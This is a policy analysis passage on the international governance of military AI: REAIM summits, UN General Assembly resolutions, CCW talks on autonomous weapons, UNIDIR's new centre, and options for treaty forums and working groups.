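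The splintering argument is weaker for everyone else. The texts are mostly consistent on lawful use, human responsibility, testing and training. A Kenyan official who followed the Pathways would not violate anything in the Assembly's resolutions or the GGE's report. Several sets of advice are a nuisance for a government that mainly buys its systems abroad, but they do not contradict each other.

The strain on staff and attention is more serious. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main international work on AI. The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven major non-UN initiatives it examined, and 118 belonged to none. Those initiatives mostly concerned civilian AI, but the same small foreign ministries have to follow the military talks. Each new forum therefore tends to increase the influence of governments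 with enough staff to attend.

Real contradictions between the forums would become more likely if they moved from advice to binding rules. For example, one group of states might ban all autonomous weapons that target people, while the CCW adopted a protocol that allowed some of them under certain conditions. A government could then join the weaker agreement and claim to be acting responsibly under international law. Opponents of the CCW's draft protocol on cluster munitions feared a similar outcome in 2011.

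## Linking coalitions to established institutions

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit, chaired the CCW's expert group and, with South Korea, wrote the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. Few governments take on so many roles at once, but many start an initiative in a small group and use a standing institution to widen support for it. Results depend on what the group brings to the institution and whether the institution can act on it.

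### From the Seoul summit to resolution 79/239

The Seoul summit closed on 10 September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December. The Netherlands and South Korea asked the Assembly to take up the subject of military AI, not to approve the Blueprint for Action. Seeking approval would have meant presenting a finished text to about 130 governments that had not endorsed it, including China, which had just declined to do so.

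The sponsors already knew something about what other governments wanted, because REAIM's organisers had consulted those governments region by region. Singapore co-hosted the Asian meeting in February 2024 and found that states there treated building their own expertise as the first step, as Afina and Mannsperger report in *Benchmark I*, UNIDIR's account of its 2025 conference. The draft resolution needed only a majority, so the sponsors could proceed without Russia's agreement.

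The sponsors also arranged for the work to continue after the vote. The resolution ordered a report from the secretary-general, to which governments, companies, academics and campaigners could contribute. UNIDIR held its conference a few weeks before the deadline for contributions, and speakers there presented the Dutch, Emirati, Singaporean and Chinese approaches to military AI. The sponsors then built their 2025 resolution on the report and proposed the Geneva exchanges.

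| | Seoul Blueprint | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Military AI as a whole | Military AI as a whole |
| What it asks of governments | Accept principles on responsibility and on explaining and tracing outputs | Assess the implications and send in views |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over critical actions | No equivalent commitment |
| Companies and researchers | Attended the summit | Could contribute to the report |
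| Russia | Not invited | Voted against, but sent a contribution |
| Support | 61 endorsers | 159 votes |

The discussions kept their broad scope when they moved to the UN. Afina and Mannsperger consider the resolution a landmark because it extends beyond autonomous weapons to command and control, intelligence, decision support, logistics, training and cyber operations. The discussions also stayed open to companies and scholars, as the summits had been. In *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement to the First Committee, the Dutch delegate said that the sponsors wanted to "sustain this spirit" by opening the exchanges to everyone with a stake in the subject.

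Most of the Blueprint's practical content was left out of the General Assembly's first resolution. The Blueprint told defence ministries that their staff should be able to explain what a system had recommended, while the resolution mainly told them to think about the subject and report their views. The Assembly took up human control over nuclear weapons only a year later, in a separate resolution with far less support. These omissions probably explain part of why the first resolution gained more support than the Blueprint, since China voted for it after declining the Blueprint.

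The sponsors could have gone directly to the Assembly in 2023, as Austria did with autonomous weapons. Holding summits first gave them a core group of supporters and time to test their ideas. But Mexico, Iran and Russia all objected to vocabulary that the summits had settled without a UN debate. A coalition that wants to pass its work to a universal body may do better to leave some important terms open for that body to negotiate.

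### Acting as a bloc under the consensus rule

A small group can also work inside an institution by making a joint proposal that the other members have to answer. The seven states that asked the CCW for treaty negotiations in October 2026 came from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, so opponents could not easily dismiss the idea as regional. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven left out specific prohibitions and proposed to build on the elements that every party had accepted in September. A government could therefore support negotiations without first deciding what to ban.

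Their one-year deadline also made the Peruvian ambassador's two-year plan look moderate, and a clear majority soon supported that plan. But a bloc cannot outvote anyone in the CCW. It can make an objector's position more awkward, which matters little to a government that doesn't mind being isolated.

Members of large blocs also have to agree with one another. The European Union supported an "ambitious negotiating mandate" at the conference but left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Three of its members, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had formally proposed a protocol. The common position had the backing of 27 governments but was weaker than the three members' proposal.

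### Open lists and small technical groups

Some coalitions finish a text and let other states endorse it later, as with the Montreux Document on private military companies and the REAIM Pathways. States that join later have no say in the wording, so this approach suits practical advice better than rules that require sacrifices. Someone also has to keep recruiting new endorsers, which the United States stopped doing for the Political Declaration.

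A universal body can also choose the subjects and leave the technical work to smaller groups. For example, the UN General Assembly could ask for a common format for recording tests of military AI. A few defence ministries could write one, try it on their own systems and report the results to the Assembly. Other countries could then use the format to question a supplier about how its software had performed.

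Defence officials have worked quickly in small groups on other subjects. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, officials discussed threats to undersea infrastructure in 2025. A year later, countries at the conference launched an initiative to draw up guiding principles and good practices for protecting it, Small Wars Journal reports. They did not have to settle the legal status of the meeting first, an issue that had taken up much of the negotiation over the UN's exchanges on military AI.

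The UN's new permanent mechanism on cyber security divides its work in a similar way, but inside one universal body, with thematic groups dealing with particular subjects between the main meetings. At the first main session, in July 2026, states discussed a directory of contact points that officials can use to reach their counterparts in other governments, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A directory for incidents involving military AI would be a sensible early project, because a state could join without revealing how its weapons work.

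If the small groups meet outside the UN, they have no obligation to report back to it. Armed forces, including those of the AUKUS partners, keep many test results secret. Suppliers may already have built their products around a standard by the time it reaches the General Assembly, which would leave governments outside the groups little choice but to accept it.

### UNIDIR's centre in Geneva

Summits end after two days, and UN working groups usually close when their mandates expire. UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security partly to keep the work going in between. It launched the centre in Geneva on 17 June 2026, the last day of the exchanges on military AI, after hosting a morning briefing there that it organised with Switzerland and Pakistan (UNIDIR, 2026).

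The centre does research, brings together people who rarely meet, and gives governments practical help. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who headed the institute's technology programme, said early research would cover AI agents, the spread of military AI, and links with cyber and biological security. The centre also plans to write a lexicon of AI security terms and guidance for national defence strategies.

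Singapore told the 2025 conference that inconsistent terms and misunderstandings between delegations were obstacles to common rules. The lexicon could help delegations that mean different things by "autonomy". It would help less with "responsible", because governments disagree about who should judge responsibility as well as what the word means.

Much of this work predates the centre. UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024 and identified six priorities, including trust, data practices and the human role. These priorities shaped the programme of the 2025 conference. UNIDIR (2026) now lists the roundtable and the conference under the centre, along with an online policy portal and its voluntary framework for companies. It is also starting work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. ABC News reports that these groups already use AI for planning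 and logistics.

UNIDIR's centre has taken on some of the permanent dialogue and expert advice that governments left out of the Pathways. UNIDIR describes the centre as a permanent platform, with an advisory council of experts and a forum for governments, companies and researchers. UNIDIR could set these up itself, without waiting for states to negotiate a new organisation. The centre's team also includes people who were involved in REAIM, such as Yasmin Afina, who took part in its regional consultations.

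An institute can preserve knowledge and help new delegates catch up, but it cannot commit a government to anything. The centre's page lists eight staff below the director, too few to advise many countries closely. Funding from all five major nuclear powers helps protect the centre from accusations of taking sides, but any of them could stop paying if they disliked the results.

Microsoft supported the roundtable from the start and is helping UNIDIR develop guidelines for firms that make military AI. The guidelines would be less practical without input from companies, which know things about testing and design that diplomats don't. But companies also have an interest in standards they can easily meet. UNIDIR could offer reassurance by publishing the companies' comments on its drafts alongside those of governments and campaigners.

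### Autonomous weapons after the November decision

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons must now decide whether to work only in the CCW until 2028, ask the General Assembly to start a separate process, or negotiate a treaty among willing states.

| | CCW until 2028 | General Assembly process | Separate treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely participants | The CCW's 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States | Most UN members, possibly Russia, probably not the current US administration | States that support a treaty, perhaps with others observing |
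| Decision rule | Consensus | Chosen by the Assembly, which can allow votes | Chosen by the participants, probably with a vote if consensus fails |
| Main risk | No treaty, and two more years of deployment | Major powers boycott or ignore it | Few members with autonomous weapons to give up |
| Who favours it | Russia and the United States, for non-binding work; Switzerland and Japan value a forum that includes the major powers | Some campaigners; Austria has kept the option open | Some campaigners, if the UN route fails |

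Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reports. Treaty supporters lose little in the short run by staying in the CCW. They can try to strengthen the draft's wording, and the United States and Russia take part in the talks and can say what they would accept.

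During the conference, Russia's foreign ministry called it premature to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes. The treaty's supporters will lose a prominent ally when UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. In his message to the conference, he asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

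Campaigners responded to the result by calling for a different forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, also concluded that states serious about protecting people must now go elsewhere. Neither explained how a new process would work.

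A General Assembly process could start meeting in 2028 if the First Committee approved it in autumn 2027 and the full Assembly agreed that December. But many governments would probably object to opening a second negotiation before the GGE had finished.

Waiting for the GGE could delay talks until 2030, because the First Committee meets in October and the CCW's parties usually meet in November. In October 2028, as in 2026, governments would have to vote without knowing what the CCW would decide. If they waited for the result, their next regular opportunity to vote would be in autumn 2029. If the talks then took as long as those on the Arms Trade Treaty, they would last until about 2033.

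The Assembly could avoid this delay by adopting a resolution in 2027 or 2028 that schedules talks for 2029 unless the CCW agrees to negotiate a binding protocol first. This would respect the GGE's mandate and give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise. They might also call it an ultimatum and become less cooperative, but treaty supporters have tried making concessions for two years without getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

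Governments could start a separate treaty sooner, as they did on mines and cluster munitions. They would need to agree on what to ban and find a host willing to pay for meetings and set a deadline. The 163 states that voted for Austria's resolution might not all join. Many of them want a treaty only if it includes the major powers, and Russia's neighbours would be especially reluctant to accept limits that Russia had rejected.

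Stop Killer Robots told states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published before the conference, that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations. That is good advice if the aim is a treaty of any kind, but it is less persuasive for a government that cares mainly about one neighbour's weapons, since the forum may determine whether that neighbour takes part.

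### A majority route inside the CCW

Stop Killer Robots also pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party send the UN secretary-general a written proposal to negotiate a new protocol. The secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state.

By September 2026, 70 CCW parties had said they favoured negotiations based on the GGE's text, five more than the procedure requires. A conference would also let in states that have no vote in the CCW, including many in the Caribbean. Because the negotiation would stay connected to the existing treaty, it might be more acceptable than a separate process.

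The margin is small, though. Brazil's joint statement called for negotiations "within the CCW", and some of the states that supported it may have meant negotiations by consensus. Others might consider the final GGE report too weak a starting point. A proposal now would also conflict with the mandate the parties accepted in November, so several supporters might prefer to wait until the GGE reports.

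A majority can call the conference, but adopting a protocol there might still require consensus. Russia and the United States would surely insist on it, since it is the CCW's usual rule. If they succeeded, supporters would again be in a negotiation that one state could block. Supporters would therefore need to agree on the voting rules among themselves before writing to the secretary-general.

### Designing a working group on military AI

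Whatever states decide about autonomous weapons, they will still have to decide what to do about the rest of military AI. The "structured dialogue" that the First Committee approved in October 2026 may lead to an open-ended working group, which most states at the June exchanges seemed to want. Its sponsors would have to choose a decision rule, a list of subjects and terms of access for people outside government.

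According to Just Security, a promise to decide by consensus might attract the United States and Russia. It would also let either country stop the group from producing anything. A group that could decide by vote might write stronger recommendations, but armies that had opposed the recommendations would be free to ignore them.

The group could require consensus for recommendations but let a majority approve the agenda, the timetable and the list of speakers. A state could then veto advice to its armed forces but could not do what Russia repeatedly did in the CCW and stop the meeting itself. If the group failed to agree, the chair could publish a personal summary so that the work was not lost. Russia might reject even this compromise, but refusing to let others meet is harder to defend on national security grounds than vetoing a recommendation.

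The choice of subjects matters as much. A broad mandate covering everything from logistics to targeting would satisfy the most states, but governments might repeat the general speeches they have already made in several forums. Some states in Geneva preferred a few specific topics.

Decision-support software would be a good first subject because the GGE's mandate leaves it out, so the work would not repeat the talks on autonomous weapons. A working group could examine how much time officers need to check a recommendation, what information a screen should show them, and what records an army should keep.

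Even a narrow group should probably discuss benefits as well as risks. Singapore argued at UNIDIR's 2025 conference that training focused only on risks leaves countries poorly prepared to make their own decisions about technology. A navy deciding whether to buy mine-detection software needs to know when it saves sailors' lives and when it fails. Defence officials are more likely to attend if the group also helps them do their work, though campaigners may fear that talk of benefits will delay restrictions.

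States would also argue over access for companies and campaigners, as they did over the June exchanges. At the CCW's review conference, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The Netherlands wants outside experts to keep guiding the work.

A military AI group could follow the example of the cyber mechanism's July session, where states dealt with the accreditation of outside participants on the opening day and held a separate dialogue with them two days later. The group could then close some meetings so that officials could discuss accidents or tests in confidence. Companies should be able to explain how a system works, but governments would be wise to keep them out of the final drafting, as REAIM's hosts did.

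### More meetings than small delegations can attend

A new group would join a crowded calendar. A diplomat who wanted to follow only AI weapons, military AI and cyber security had at least seven meetings to consider after January 2026, in addition to the GGE's first session of the year:

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 February | Third REAIM summit | A Coruña |
| 15–17 June | UN exchanges on military AI | Geneva |
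| 18–19 June | UNIDIR's conference on AI, security and ethics | Geneva |
| 20–24 July | First main session of the cyber mechanism | New York |
| August–September | Final GGE session before the review conference | Geneva |
| October–November | First Committee | New York |
| 16–20 November | CCW review conference | Geneva |

A large foreign ministry can send a different specialist to each forum. A small one may ask the same person to cover military AI, chemical weapons, small arms and outer space. That person may support a new process in principle but have no time to prepare for it, which leaves more of the drafting to states with larger delegations. Just Security warns of this "process fatigue".

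Scheduling meetings back to back would help. Holding UNIDIR's June conference straight after the UN exchanges saved visitors a second journey to Geneva. According to Just Security, Geneva may become the permanent home of these discussions. That would suit governments with arms control specialists there, but some small states do most of their disarmament work in New York and would need travel money or a way to speak online.

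UNIDIR also publishes summaries of the cyber meetings. They are written with AI tools, checked by people, and carry a warning that they may contain errors. An absent diplomat can use them to follow a debate, but not to object to a sentence before the meeting adopts it.

There are two broad ways to deal with duplication. Just Security favours a UN working group as the "center of gravity" for military AI, but accepts that no single forum will cover everything. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, says the goal is better coordination rather than one unified framework, and UNIDIR presents its centre as a complement to existing efforts. With a main forum, a small state could more easily decide where to send its only specialist. Keeping the others would let work continue if one government blocked or abandoned the main forum.

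Adding a working group will reduce the burden only if states do less elsewhere. Merging the GGE into the new group would require a difficult decision in the CCW, and American and Chinese officials have no reason to move their private talks to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea have more control over the overlap between their UN resolutions and REAIM. They could encourage future hosts to stop negotiating declarations, leave common texts to the UN, and use the summits to connect governments with the companies that build military AI. Kenya could try this in Nairobi in April 2027.
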